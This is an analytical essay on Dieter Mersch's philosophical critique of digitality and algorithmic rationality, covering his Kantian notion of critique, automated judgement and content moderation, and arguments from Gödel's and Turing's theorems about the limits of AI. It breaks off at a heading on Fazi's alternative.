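# Dieter Mersch's Critique of Digitality and Digital Culture

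## Who Mersch is, what he has written on digitality, and the terms he uses

Dieter Mersch (born 1951) is a German philosopher of media and art. Over more than a decade he has written a series of essays, and recently a book, on digitality, the condition of a culture whose knowledge, communication and decisions depend on digital computation. He holds that computation can handle only what people can first divide into units, count and process by fixed rules, and that much of thought, social life and art does not take that form. His critique focuses on the mathematics of computation, whereas many critics of the digital world write about surveillance or monopoly. He argues that machines neither think nor make art, partly on the basis of proofs from the 1930s by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that formal reasoning has limits.

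Mersch studied mathematics and philosophy in Cologne, Bochum and Darmstadt. In 2004 he became a professor of media theory in Potsdam, and in 2013 he moved to the Zurich University of the Arts, where he ran the Institute for Theory until 2021. Diaphanes, which has published several of his books, lists his fields as media philosophy, aesthetics, semiotics (the theory of signs), hermeneutics, post-structuralism and the philosophy of image and language. Most of his books are about art, images and interpretation, and he developed his critique of digitality alongside them.

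### The texts

Mersch wrote two early pieces in German. "Turing-Test oder das 'Fleisch' der Maschine" (2013) discusses Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its written answers from a person's. "Kritik der Operativität" (2016) appeared in the yearbook of media philosophy that Mersch co-edits. By "operativity" he means, roughly, carrying out formal operations.

Mersch (2017) named the programme a year later in *Digital Criticism*, an essay subtitled *A Critique of "Algorithmic" Reason*. He described such a critique as still unwritten and asked whether the present needed one. He began to write it in two articles published in 2019. The longer, "Ideen zu einer 'Kritik algorithmischer Rationalität'", appeared in the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie* and was aimed at philosophers. The shorter, *Kreativität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mersch 2019), applied the programme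 to research on artificial creativity for an audience of media scholars. It opens with what Mersch calls the seemingly spectacular successes of AI, among them mathematical proofs, diagnostic systems and a computer-made portrait that had just sold at Christie's.

A year later, *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence* (Mersch, 2020) dealt entirely with art made by neural networks. Mersch presented its argument as one part of a larger "Critique of Algorithmic Rationality". Within months, three colleagues at the Academy of Media Arts in Cologne replied with a *Kommentar* on the essay (Trogemann, Heck and Kuhn, 2020). They agreed with much of it but complained that it read in places like a pamphlet.

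The fullest statement is Mersch (2025), *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI do art?"), which updates the examples to include ChatGPT and text-to-image generators and, for practical reasons, limits itself to images. Its third chapter, about forty pages long, is named after the larger project and moves from logical paradox through the limits of computation to mathematical intuition. Mersch had called the critique unwritten eight years earlier, and this chapter, subtitled a "synoptic sketch", is still an outline within a book on another subject.

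Mersch also approaches digitality through social philosophy. In *Humanismen und Antihumanismen* (2024), he connects the loss of any consistent concept of society in recent philosophy with the technical destruction of social life by digital media. He sets the ancient Greek idea of *koinōnia* (community) against both. *Koinōnia* is also the theme of his essay "What is Koinōnia under Technological Conditions?" in the volume *Actor & Avatar* (2023).

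*Kritik der Digitalität*, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2022 as *Critique of Digitality*, is by the media scholar Jan Distelmeyer. Mersch appears to have written no book of that title. Distelmeyer examines interfaces, infrastructures and the ways computers take part in government. Mersch's project, at least as he defined it in 2020, leaves these concrete arrangements of digital technology to others.

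### Critique as a question about validity

Mersch uses "critique" in Immanuel Kant's sense of finding the limits within which reasoning is valid, rather than the everyday sense of complaining about what a technology does. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant asked what reason can know without help from experience. He concluded that its claims hold within certain limits, but that reason cannot, for instance, prove that the world had a beginning in time. Mersch aims to do the same for algorithms by asking how far algorithmic reasoning is valid. The German term for this kind of inquiry is *Geltungskritik*, or critique of validity.

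Suppose a bank lets a program decide who gets a loan. One critic will ask who owns the data and which neighbourhoods the decision harms. A critic of validity asks whether a rule applied to recorded data could ever determine if a person is trustworthy. That question would still apply if the bank were a charity and its records were perfect.

Mersch also takes his method from Kant. On Kant's account, nobody could perceive an object without imagination, which forms scattered impressions into a coherent whole before any concept applies to them. Mersch applies this idea to mathematics. Somebody has to invent a formal system before anyone can calculate in it, and the system's rules do not include one for inventing the next system. Algorithmic reasoning would then depend on a capacity it cannot supply, and would be valid only up to the point where that capacity is needed.

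It is easy to accept that invention comes before calculation, but harder to show that no algorithm could do the inventing, because that claim covers every possible program, including those nobody has written yet. Examples of dull computer pictures could not prove it, however many there were. Trogemann and colleagues challenge Mersch on this point. They share his distaste for AI salesmanship and accept that the systems of their day had no consciousness and did not think in the usual sense, but they deny that the general limits of algorithms are so easy to determine, though they wish they were.

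In 2017 Mersch wrote of algorithmic "reason", but by 2019 he had switched to "rationality". He explained in 2020 that he wanted to stress the formal and "instrumental" character of what computers do. "Instrumental" recalls the Frankfurt School philosopher Max Horkheimer, who used it for reason that only finds means and no longer examines ends. The switch reserves "reason" for human beings. "Rationality" is a fair label for Mersch's conclusion, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because calling the machine's activity mere rationality already assumes the difference he sets out to prove.

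By 2025 Mersch also uses "critique" in the sense of the Greek *krinein*, to separate or distinguish, and looks for criteria that would tell art from practices that do not deserve the name. He now combines a technological-mathematical critique, which holds that formal methods cannot produce the creativity promised of them, with an aesthetic critique that sets a limit on the claim that technology can make art.

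### Power, and the quarrel with Kittler

Mersch first raised the question of validity for a political purpose. Most of his 2017 essay is about power. He calls the triumph of computing the sign of "a new era of power" and writes about surveillance, technology corporations and the decay of public debate. He proposes restricting the validity of algorithmic reason only towards the end, as a way to check the flood of supposed truths and falsehoods on the internet.

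He cites precedents for this. When the Greek sophists taught people to make any case persuasive, Plato and Aristotle responded by setting standards of argument that limited rhetoric. When printing let anyone publish anything, scientists began to demand experiments that others could repeat, Diderot and d'Alembert compiled their *Encyclopédie*, and Kant wrote his critique. In Mersch's account, each new technique of communication spread claims that people could not reliably sort into true and false until a new discipline of thought helped them do so. This history suggests that a critique of algorithms is due, but it does not show where the limits of algorithms lie, so Mersch needed a different kind of inquiry for that.

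In 2020 Mersch dropped the political part of his critique to focus on the limits of algorithmic thought, regardless of who owns the algorithms. He explicitly refrains from analysing surveillance in the manner of Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, the French philosophers whose accounts of discipline and control many critics of technology use. He also leaves out the economics of data, though he does not call either kind of work irrelevant.

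The earlier essay contains a reason for the retreat. Mersch had complained that critics of digital power, WikiLeaks among them, fight it with its own technical means and so reproduce it. If he is right, a critic needs a position outside the technology, and an inquiry into validity might provide one. But Mersch does not fully maintain the separation in practice. Later in the 2020 essay, he calls machine-made art an industry, a glut of commodities whose only real rationale is economic acceleration. These judgements about markets would need the kind of evidence he had put aside at the start.

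In the 2017 essay, Mersch also argues against Friedrich Kittler (1943–2011), the German media theorist who explained culture by its hardware. Kittler liked to trace entertainment media back to war and described popular music and its electronics as a misuse of army equipment. He also centred his theory on the computer as a universal machine for discrete symbols. Mersch accepts that the computer has a long technical and mathematical ancestry but denies that this ancestry explains enough. He argues that digital technology could not have had its unparalleled success if it had come only from the abuse of military machines.

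He puts the break in the 1970s, some decades after the first computers. Computers were shrinking to a size that individuals could own, and within two decades they absorbed the older media into a single "meta-medium" that the existing telephone network could connect. He thinks these changes would not have been decisive without the Californian counterculture, whose members saw the computer as a tool of emancipation from the state. Here he follows the historian Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. His main example is Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook for people who wanted to live outside industrial society, then published a software catalogue, and in 1985 helped found an early online community, the WELL.

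Mersch and Kittler disagree about causes. Mersch does not dispute Kittler's description of the computer as a machine that handles discrete symbols by rule, and he relies on much the same description himself. His later work does move away from Kittler's concerns. The 2019 article on creativity, as Mersch summarizes it, starts less from the models of computer science than from the mathematics underneath them, and a year later he set the study of power aside. These changes show a different interest, but they are not yet an argument that a theory of hardware and war is wrong about the computer.

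### The technical vocabulary

Mersch's argument relies heavily on mathematics, so it depends on some terms with exact meanings. Discretization means dividing something into distinct units so that a code can represent it. A compact disc, for example, stores 44,100 numerical measurements for each second of a sound channel. It doesn't record what happened between those measurements, although the loss hardly matters for sound within the range of human hearing.

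An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps that leads from an input to an output. The classic example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, the first step is to divide 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12. Dividing 18 by 12 then leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6.

Turing gave this rather loose idea a precise form in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an unlimited tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. One such machine adds 1 to a number written in strokes by moving right past the strokes, writing another in the first empty square and halting. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine. Logicians generally accept that some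 Turing machine could work out anything a person could work out by following rules mechanically. They cannot prove this, because the everyday notion of a mechanical rule is not a mathematical object.

A function is computable if a single algorithm can produce all its values. The function that takes *n* to the *n*th prime number is computable, however slow the calculation becomes. Another function gives, for each *n*, the largest number of strokes that any halting two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states can leave on a tape that starts empty. It has a definite value for every *n*, but no algorithm can produce them all. So mathematicians can define functions that machines cannot compute. Mersch blurs this distinction in 2017, when he credits the universal machine with all "calculable or mathematically representable problems". The machine can solve all the calculable problems, but not all the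 mathematically representable ones. His later argument depends on this difference.

"Decidable" is the corresponding word for yes-or-no problems that some algorithm answers correctly in every case. An algorithm can determine whether any given whole number is prime, for example, but Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Decidability in this sense does not depend on the zeros and ones of computer code, since a Turing machine may use any finite alphabet and an undecidable problem stays undecidable in all of them. Nor does it concern the decisions that judges and voters make. Mersch's 2017 description of the computer as a "decision machine" draws on all of these meanings, so the reader has to distinguish them.

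A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check any proof in it. In Peano arithmetic, the standard example, one can derive 2 + 2 = 4 line by line from a few axioms about zero and "the next number", without relying on what the signs mean.

These notions are about ninety years old, but they still apply. Mersch correctly points out that neural networks are not fundamentally more powerful than Turing machines, since a network that runs on an ordinary computer computes only computable functions. Trogemann and colleagues dispute how much follows from this. They reply that treating a computer as a formal system is one of several ways to describe it, and perhaps a poor one for a program that learns, interacts with other programs and responds to its surroundings.

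The remaining term, reflecting judgement, comes from Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which distinguishes two ways of judging a particular case. In determining judgement, we already have a rule and apply it, as a traffic warden does with a parking limit. In reflecting judgement, we have only the case and must look for a rule or concept that fits. Kant treated judgements of beauty as one kind of reflecting judgement, since no list of a painting's properties would oblige everyone to find it beautiful. Mersch finds the same capacity in mathematicians, who must invent a new system when the old one is no longer adequate and have no rule for doing so.

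## Digital culture as mathematization: data, binary decisions and automated judgement

The 2017 essay on algorithmic reason depends on a diagnosis that Mersch calls mathematization. He means that people increasingly approach the world, including thought, action, communication and public life, through a single scheme that admits only quantities. He speaks of a "hegemonic act", so he means more than the spread of useful calculation. The diagnosis would apply to a hospital whose managers could no longer recognise a good ward except by its figures, but not to one that merely counts its beds.

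### From units to solvable problems

Mersch's argument needs four premises. First, digital technology divides whatever it handles into separate units. Second, these units become data, which programs can store and process. Third, every operation on the data amounts to a choice between two values, true or false, 0 or 1. Fourth, machines make such choices so reliably that people think the right algorithm could solve any problem. Mersch calls this the "appearance of solubility". He compares it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that could calculate the whole future of the universe from the present state of every particle. In his view, digital culture has extended this dream of prediction from nature to politics and society. Networks support this dream because a company can represent people as points and their contacts as lines, then estimate their desires from the pattern.

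Digital technology does work with separate units, but less follows from this than Mersch wants. Engineers can usually make the gaps between units too small to matter, as they did with the compact disc. The information that designers leave out of a data record altogether matters far more. A thermometer accurate to a millionth of a degree would still not show that the patient is frightened. That kind of loss supports Mersch's complaint about data, but paper forms lose information in the same way.

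Mersch is wrong to describe digital logic as strictly binary, with no room for vagueness or intermediate states. The byte 11010100, for example, is the binary number for 212, and a program that treats 0 as impossible and 255 as certain will read it as a probability of about 0.83. Each of the eight digits has only two possible values, but the byte can express 256 degrees of confidence, and a longer string can express many more. Weather forecasts, spam filters and language models all work with such degrees. The Stuttgart philosopher Daniel Martin Feige notes in *Kritik der Digitalisierung* (2025) that language models calculate probabilities to answer questions.

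Mersch is at least partly aware of this. In the same essay he objects that digital systems turn judgement into averaging and leave verification to probability theory, which is hard to reconcile with a purely either-or logic. Two years later he mentioned logics with more than two truth values and argued that even these could not accommodate a joke or the understanding of a simple thought. This objection is better because it doesn't depend on the number of truth values. But language models now explain jokes and write passable ones, so he would have to say why that is not understanding.

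The process does often end in a binary decision, such as whether a post stays up or whether a defendant goes to prison. But people built these choices into their institutions long before computers, and people also decide how high a program's score must be to trigger action.

Mersch's claim that problems appear soluble is about what people believe, so facts about binary code cannot establish it. He offers no surveys or interviews, though the attitude he describes is familiar from technology companies' advertising. Programming can also teach people that some problems have no algorithmic solution. In Arnold, Bernhardt and colleagues' *Digitalität von A bis Z*, a 2024 handbook that Feige co-edited, the philosopher of technology Christian Schröter points out that a working machine lets people find out whether an algorithm can solve a given problem. Mersch does allow one exception to the either-or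 rule, Turing's undecidability, which later became a main support of his critique.

By 2019 Mersch had also refined his idea of mathematics. He now wrote that digitization and algorithms are only "provinces" of it, limited to what machines can compute and decide. They cover only problems that already have a formal shape and can be solved numerically, by equations or by approximation. Mathematics as a whole studies structures, including spaces, relations and problems that no algorithm solves. A mathematician can prove, for example, that an unbroken curve that starts below a line and ends above it must cross the line somewhere, without calculating where. Mersch's target is therefore a "restricted code" that people mistake for the whole of mathematics. This view is fairer than the 2017 version, though it oddly implies that a society that reduced everything to computation would suffer from too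 little mathematics.

He adds that computation looks limitless only to someone who assumes that the world coincides with signs or writing. But people have used written signs for thousands of years, so he needs to explain why the scheme became dominant only recently.

### How new is the break?

Mersch traces this to the Californian counterculture and its hopes for the personal computer. He quotes Stewart Brand's later verdict that "psychedelic drugs, communes, and Buckminster Fuller domes were a dead end", whereas computers led somewhere. People who had failed to build communities without hierarchy on the land hoped to build them online. According to Mersch, they got multinational corporations that divide 95 per cent of the internet among themselves, though he gives no source for the figure. These companies tell users what to want next through recommendations that begin "You might also enjoy".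 Mersch thinks this is worse than control because it releases people only to consume more. He thinks cyberculture both fulfilled and ruined the counterculture, and that theorists of the digital inherited the confusion.

This is a persuasive account of Silicon Valley's language and of why some critics expected the computer itself to defeat the powers that owned it, but it explains the worldwide success of digital technology less well. In the 1980s, independently of the Californian communes, the French state's telephone service put Minitel terminals into millions of homes, where people used them to look up numbers, book trains and chat with strangers. Anna-Verena Nosthoff, in *Kybernetik und Kritik*, looks for the origins of digitalization in cybernetics, the science of communication and control. Mersch notes that Brand borrowed his basic vocabulary from cybernetics, so the counterculture may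 have popularised a way of thinking that others had already worked out.

The philosopher Sybille Krämer raises a more basic difficulty in *Der Stachel des Digitalen* (2025), where she finds an "embryonic" digitality in writing and print, long before the first computer. According to Christopher Nunn's (2025) review, which shares the book's title, Krämer defines the digital as dividing something continuous into discrete elements that people can recombine. The alphabet already does this to speech. She also points to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 calculated the sequences of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and used them to develop a method for estimating what comes next. Today's chatbots use the statistics of tokens, which are short groups of letters. Fluent readers reproduce such patterns whenever they write, without ever noticing them.

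If Krämer is right, discretization cannot be what is wrong with digital culture, because Kant's *Critiques* also consist of a few recombined letters. Mersch could reply with his 2019 account, which treats discretization as only one ingredient of algorithmic rationality, alongside data and programming. The new element would then be automatic processing, such as sorting texts and selecting who reads them next, which print does not do. Mersch could still claim that digital culture breaks with earlier culture, but he could no longer criticize the computer merely for dividing things into units.

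Feige defends the break more directly. He agrees with Jürgen Habermas that the new media mark a turning point comparable to the introduction of printing, and he rejects histories that treat digitization as the completion of something the alphabet began. He argues that precursors can be recognized only afterwards, and he borrows Slavoj Žižek's example that Kafka produced his own predecessors. Nobody could have grouped those earlier writers together as forerunners before Kafka wrote. In the same way, Leibniz could be seen as a pioneer of the computer only once computers existed.

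For Feige, what is new is the layer of data behind people's actions. Data are signs made for machines, unlike letters, which are made for people to read. People produce data with every click but cannot read them as they read language. His example is the mobile phone. The concept of a phone does not require it to record its owner's movements, but he thinks it is no accident that phones now do. These records, combined with information about shopping, food and choice of partners, become profiles that companies can trade. The companies then treat people's actions as behaviour to predict and control.

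This is close to Mersch's 2017 essay, and Feige, like Mersch, takes the idea of instrumental reason from the Frankfurt School. But Feige describes a mechanism and a motive, while Mersch often conveys only a mood. Feige also refuses to judge the present by the world before computers, which he thinks was also full of false relations. Mersch denies that he is a cultural pessimist, though his talk of restoring judgement suggests that people once had more of it. Feige's introduction and Krämer's foreword do not name Mersch, so their disagreements with him are implicit.

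### An ironic post and a court sentence

Mersch suspects that digital communication has damaged the concept of the social. He asks whether data have taken the place of knowledge and operativity that of practice, and whether people now settle for references instead of reflection, for participation instead of justice, and for accessibility where they once wanted trust. He doesn't explain these pairs, but some are easy to illustrate. A council may let every resident comment online on a new road, yet the road may still be unjust to the people who live beside it. An employee who answers messages at midnight is accessible, but that doesn't show that she keeps her word. The contrast between reference and reflection works less well, since a link from a claim to its source can help a reader think. The distinctions are worth keeping, but whether people have lost them is an empirical matter, and Mersch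 raises it only as a question.

He is more definite about automated judgement. He argues that programs fail where a decision requires good sense about an individual case, as in law and morals, or the ability to tell deception from irony. Suppose somebody posts after a flood: "Relax, the flood is a hoax. My sofa has always had fish in it." The platform bans false claims about disasters and uses a program to find them. The program splits the post into tokens, compares them with patterns from posts that moderators have labelled, and produces a score of 0.83. The platform removes the joke because it removes every post that scores above 0.8.

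Suppose also that the score is accurate, so that 83 of every 100 posts with this score do spread a falsehood. The program is then right about the group, but 17 of every 100 people have still lost an innocent post. The score cannot identify them because all 100 posts have the same one. Mersch is concerned with the singular, meaning the individual case as distinct from every class or average. The joke depends on the fish, on the photographs of a flooded kitchen that the author posted an hour earlier, and on readers who know her. The method also struggles with original jokes because few earlier posts resemble them. Mersch says the same of new ideas in general, which statistics cannot cover because they depart from the norm.

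An engineer would answer that the program had too little information. With the photographs, the replies and the author's earlier posts, the class of similar cases would shrink and the score might fall to 0.05. Current language models can process all of this and explain why the fish show that the post is a joke. Mersch therefore can't base his argument on the claim that programs never detect irony. He also reports no error rates. A fair comparison would need them for human moderators too, who delete jokes when they are tired or don't know the author.

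Mersch could still insist that a better score is not yet a judgement. He would have some support from Krämer, who, in Nunn's account, compares chatbots with a procedure Leibniz recommended, in which people calculate with symbols and ignore their meaning for a while. People return to the meaning afterwards, but chatbots, Krämer argues, never do. Kant's reflecting judgement suggests another difference. A moderator who meets a kind of satire that the rule was not written for may decide that the rule is bad and look for a better one, which is a different task from estimating how well a post fits the rule. But a platform could also use a language model to propose the better rule. Mersch would then have to show why the proposal does not count as judgement, and in 2017 he gives no argument for that.

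Sentencing may be a stronger example for Mersch, although he mentions legal judgements only in passing. A defendant could accept that a risk score is accurate for people with his record and still object that the court should sentence him for what he did. This objection concerns what a court owes the individual defendant, so it would hold even if the prediction were perfect.

### Circular remedies and human judgement

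Technology companies use software to find and delete false news, which software also helped to spread. Mersch complains that this is "an algorithmic solution of the algorithmic". He calls it circular because it relies on programming alone to draw boundaries that people should draw using their conscience and their understanding of social life.

Using a technology against its own bad effects is not circular. Mersch's precedent, the *Encyclopédie*, was a set of printed books directed against the excesses of print. It could help because its editors had standards of knowledge that did not come from the printing press. By the same reasoning, a filter is circular only if nobody outside it sets the standard, and people usually write a platform's rules and label at least some of the training examples. The charge of circularity fits better where a company trains one program on the decisions of another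 and gives users no way to appeal.

Krämer is more hopeful. According to Nunn, she holds that people can in principle manage the problems of digitization by digital means, as long as those means remain embedded in a culture's social, economic, legal, political and institutional life. In the case of the flood joke, the program might only place the post in a queue, a person would decide, and the author would receive reasons that she could contest.

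Mersch's own remedy is a "restitution of the faculty of discrimination", meaning the human ability to tell credible information from arbitrary claims, which he locates in people's capacity for self-criticism and reflection. He does not say who should exercise this faculty, by what procedure, or with what power over the companies. He admits that proposals so far have been muddled and ineffective, and takes this as a sign of how difficult the task is. His later work on *koinōnia* doesn't answer these questions either. *Humanismen und Antihumanismen* presents *koinōnia* as the relationship that first makes a community ethical and distinguishes it from formal models such as participation, so it would be even harder for a legislator or a moderator to apply.

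The omission matters because of the volume of posts. Suppose a platform receives 500 million posts a day and a moderator needs 20 seconds for each. One moderator can judge 1,440 posts in an eight-hour shift, so the platform would need about 347,000 moderators at work every day. Unless people post far less, which Mersch does not propose, programs will have to select most of the cases that reach a human judge.

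## Do the theorems of Gödel and Turing limit artificial intelligence?

In 2017 Mersch complained that programs lack judgement but gave no reason why they must, and in his two articles of 2019 he looked for one. Other philosophers had already offered several. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers Chinese questions correctly by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people think with their whole bodies. Mersch accepts such objections but thinks they do not go far enough, because they do not address the mathematics of computation. Every program is a mathematical machine, he reasons, so a limit proved for all such machines would hold for any AI system, however much engineers improved it.

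Mersch finds three limits. Any formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, there are more functions than programs to compute them, and only a creative leap leads from one formal system to a stronger one. Gödel and Turing proved the first two claims. The third is Mersch's own interpretation of a later paper by Turing, which does not support the claim as he states it.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

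In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to secure mathematics with a formal system that was complete, consistent and decidable. Trogemann (2025) defines a system as complete if it proves every true statement in its language, consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and decidable if there is a way to determine, for every statement, whether the system proves it. In 1930 Gödel seemed to help Hilbert by showing that the standard rules of elementary logic are complete. A year later he showed that no consistent formal system proves every true statement of arithmetic.

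Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that is consistent, has axioms that an algorithm can list, and can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. For each such system, there is a sentence of arithmetic that the system neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) The theorem does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone, in which an algorithm can decide every question.

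Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then built a sentence G that amounts to "no number codes a proof of G". If the system proved G, some number would code that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, and so would also prove the negation of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. Gödel's second theorem shows that such a system also cannot prove its own consistency.

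Mersch states Gödel's incompleteness theorem without the condition that the system be consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language, so it has no unprovable truths. The omission matters because the best-known argument from Gödel against AI fails because of this condition.

Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

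Mersch calls Gödel's and Turing's results equivalent, but it is more accurate to say that a version of Gödel's theorem follows from Turing's. If a formal system that proved only truths could settle whether any given program halts, a computer could answer every such question by listing the system's proofs until it found the answer. Turing proved that no computer can answer all of these questions, so the system must leave some open.

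### More functions than programs

The same trick shows that some functions have no program. Programs are finite texts, so we can list them all by length, and alphabetically within each length. The table shows an invented beginning of such a list, with each program's output for each input. A dash means the program never stops.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
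| Program 1 | 0 | **1** | 4 | 9 |
| Program 2 | 1 | 0 | **–** | – |
| Program 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| New function | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

We get the new function by going down the diagonal, adding 1 to each number and replacing each dash with 0. It differs from program 0 at input 0, from program 1 at input 1, and so on down the infinite list, so no program computes it. Writing such a program would require knowing where the dashes are, which is the halting problem again. Adding the new function to the list would not help, because the longer list has a diagonal too. Mathematicians express this by calling the set of programs countable and the set of functions uncountable.

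Mersch infers from these sizes that no algorithm can settle in general what is computable. The inference skips a step, since the count shows only that there are too few programs to compute every function. Proving that a particular question is undecidable requires an argument like the one about D. The count also does not distinguish people from machines. People define functions in finite sentences, which can be listed just as programs can, so most functions have no human definition either.

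### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a cautious conclusion, which philosophers now call Gödel's disjunction. Either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that neither people nor machines can solve. Suppose a machine could print exactly those truths of arithmetic that people can prove. Its output would form a consistent formal system, so there would be a true sentence that it never printed. People could never prove that sentence, and they could not refute it either, because it is true. So unless some problems are absolutely unsolvable, no such machine exists.

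"People" here means idealized mathematicians with endless time and paper. Actual mathematicians have published a finite number of theorems, and a simple program could print them all. The disjunction therefore doesn't directly bear on what a person or an AI system will achieve.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that the mind exceeds every machine. Lucas argued that for any machine said to equal his mathematical ability, he could construct its sentence G. The machine cannot prove G, but he can see that G is true, so he is not that machine. However, he can see this only if he knows that the machine is consistent. He can prove that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that as well. People are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege, for example, worked for years on a logical system in which Bertrand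 Russell found a contradiction in 1902. Lucas answered that people at least correct their contradictions when they notice them, but programmers can write a program that does so too.

Mersch knows that philosophers dispute this argument. He treats it as an indication that thought differs from computation, but grants that the theorems do not logically settle whether it does. He regards the idea that machines and brains are alike as an unproven hypothesis, much like the thesis that Turing machines capture everything people can do by mechanical rule. He considers the thesis about Turing machines probable, but the hypothesis about machines and brains "highly improbable", because notions such as meaning, embodiment and the social character of knowledge cannot even be reconstructed within it.

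This passage is candid, but it undermines much of his plan to go deeper than Searle and Dreyfus, because at the decisive point he relies on meaning and the body, as they did. His argument therefore depends on whether they are right, and Gödel's theorem does not help it. He also gives these grounds in a single sentence, without indicating how he arrived at the improbability. And AI does not depend on machines being like brains, since a program could do mathematics well while working in a completely different way.

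The theorems refute the belief, which Mersch attributes to digital culture, that every well-posed problem has an algorithm. They also limit AI, since no future system will correctly determine whether every program will halt. But this separates people from machines only if people escape the limit, and there is no sign that they do. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. For more than 250 years after Christian Goldbach raised the question in 1742, nobody could say whether that program would ever stop.

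Trogemann and colleagues add that diagonal proofs concern what no algorithm can do for *all* of infinitely many cases. Such proofs are little guide to how well a particular program will perform. For example, no algorithm can compute, for every *n*, the largest number of strokes that a halting Turing machine with *n* states can leave on its tape. Yet in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the case of five states, where the answer is 4,098. Its programs sorted through many millions of machines, and a computer checked the proof.

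### The leap between formal systems

Mersch's more original argument starts from Turing's 1938 dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published as a paper in 1939. Turing wanted to soften Gödel's result by extending an incomplete system L to L′, then L′ to L″, and so on. Mersch argues that no machine can make these transitions because there is no general rule for them. They require "an intuition or a creative invention", as he puts it in *(Un)creative Artificial Intelligence*, and he compares this leap to Kant's reflecting judgement.

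He misdescribes the series in 2019, when he calls L and its successors complete. A complete system would need no successor. The larger mistake concerns the step. In his first sentence Turing writes that Gödel's theorem itself "indicates means whereby" one obtains a more complete system from a given one. Gödel showed how to write the claim "this system is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic. The system cannot prove that sentence, so one adds it as a new axiom. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) gives the recipe, in which T is the starting system and Con(T) the statement that T is consistent:

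T⁰ = T, and Tⁿ⁺¹ = Tⁿ + Con(Tⁿ)

Each system is strictly stronger than the one before. A short program can write down the new axiom for T, then for T¹, and so on indefinitely. Turing called such a scheme an ordinal logic, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines as a "uniform effective means" of assigning systems to stages, where "effective" means mechanical.

The difficulty comes after infinitely many steps. One can combine T, T¹, T² and so on into a single system, which is again incomplete, and then add a statement that this system is consistent. Mathematicians number these stages with ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers. But writing the next consistency statement requires a finite description of the infinitely many axioms collected so far, in effect a program that lists the earlier stages. Many programs can describe the same stage, and the choice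 of program affects what the resulting system proves.

Turing found that a suitable choice always exists for truths stating that every number passes some mechanical test. Goldbach's claim about even numbers has this form. If such a claim is true, some description of the stage just after the first infinite one yields a system that proves it. The description is built around the claim itself. It tests one more number at each step and lists the stages correctly only if every number passes. To know that it lists the right stages, one must already know that the claim is true, so the result does not get around Gödel's theorem. Turing remarked that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) quotes him with approval. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) explains how Solomon Feferman reached all the truths of arithmetic in 1962 by adding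 a stronger kind of axiom, though the outcome again depends on the chosen description.

Turing's paper does contain something that resists mechanization, though not where Mersch locates it. No algorithm can pick out all the sound descriptions, and *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) reports that logicians still have no general account of what makes one "natural". Turing left the recognition of sound descriptions to intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgements that are "often, but by no means invariably, correct", in a passage that Mersch himself quotes. This qualification weakens Mersch's case, because the theorems rule out a program that always recognises a sound description and never errs, but not one that is right as often as a good mathematician. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that the theorems exclude intelligence only in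 a machine that must never make mistakes.

Mersch also merges intuition with Turing's "oracle", and the word still heads a section on mathematical intuition in his book of 2025. An oracle is an imaginary device that immediately and correctly answers certain questions that no machine can answer. An oracle machine computes in the ordinary way but can also consult this device. The article *Alan Turing* points out that the oracle is too powerful to be a human faculty, since it can tell whether any Turing machine is "satisfactory", which nobody can do. Turing also showed that oracle machines have their own undecidable problems, so a mind identified with such a machine would still have limits. Mersch has a partial defence because, according to the same article, Turing later mentions a different oracle that recognises sound descriptions of ordinals, which is closer to what he needed intuition for.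 But unlike intuition, this oracle would never be wrong.

A better example of a leap would be an extension that follows no recipe. When Georg Cantor began to compare the sizes of infinite sets, he introduced a new subject, for which others later found axioms, rather than adding a consistency statement to an existing system. Mersch is surely right that no known rule led Cantor there. But this does not mean that no algorithm could make such an invention, and neither Gödel nor Turing proved that none could. Adding a consistency statement is mechanical, but a program will add one to a bad system as readily as to a good one, so somebody has to decide that the original axioms deserve belief. People also make that decision fallibly, so it too lies outside the theorems.

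### Fazi's alternative

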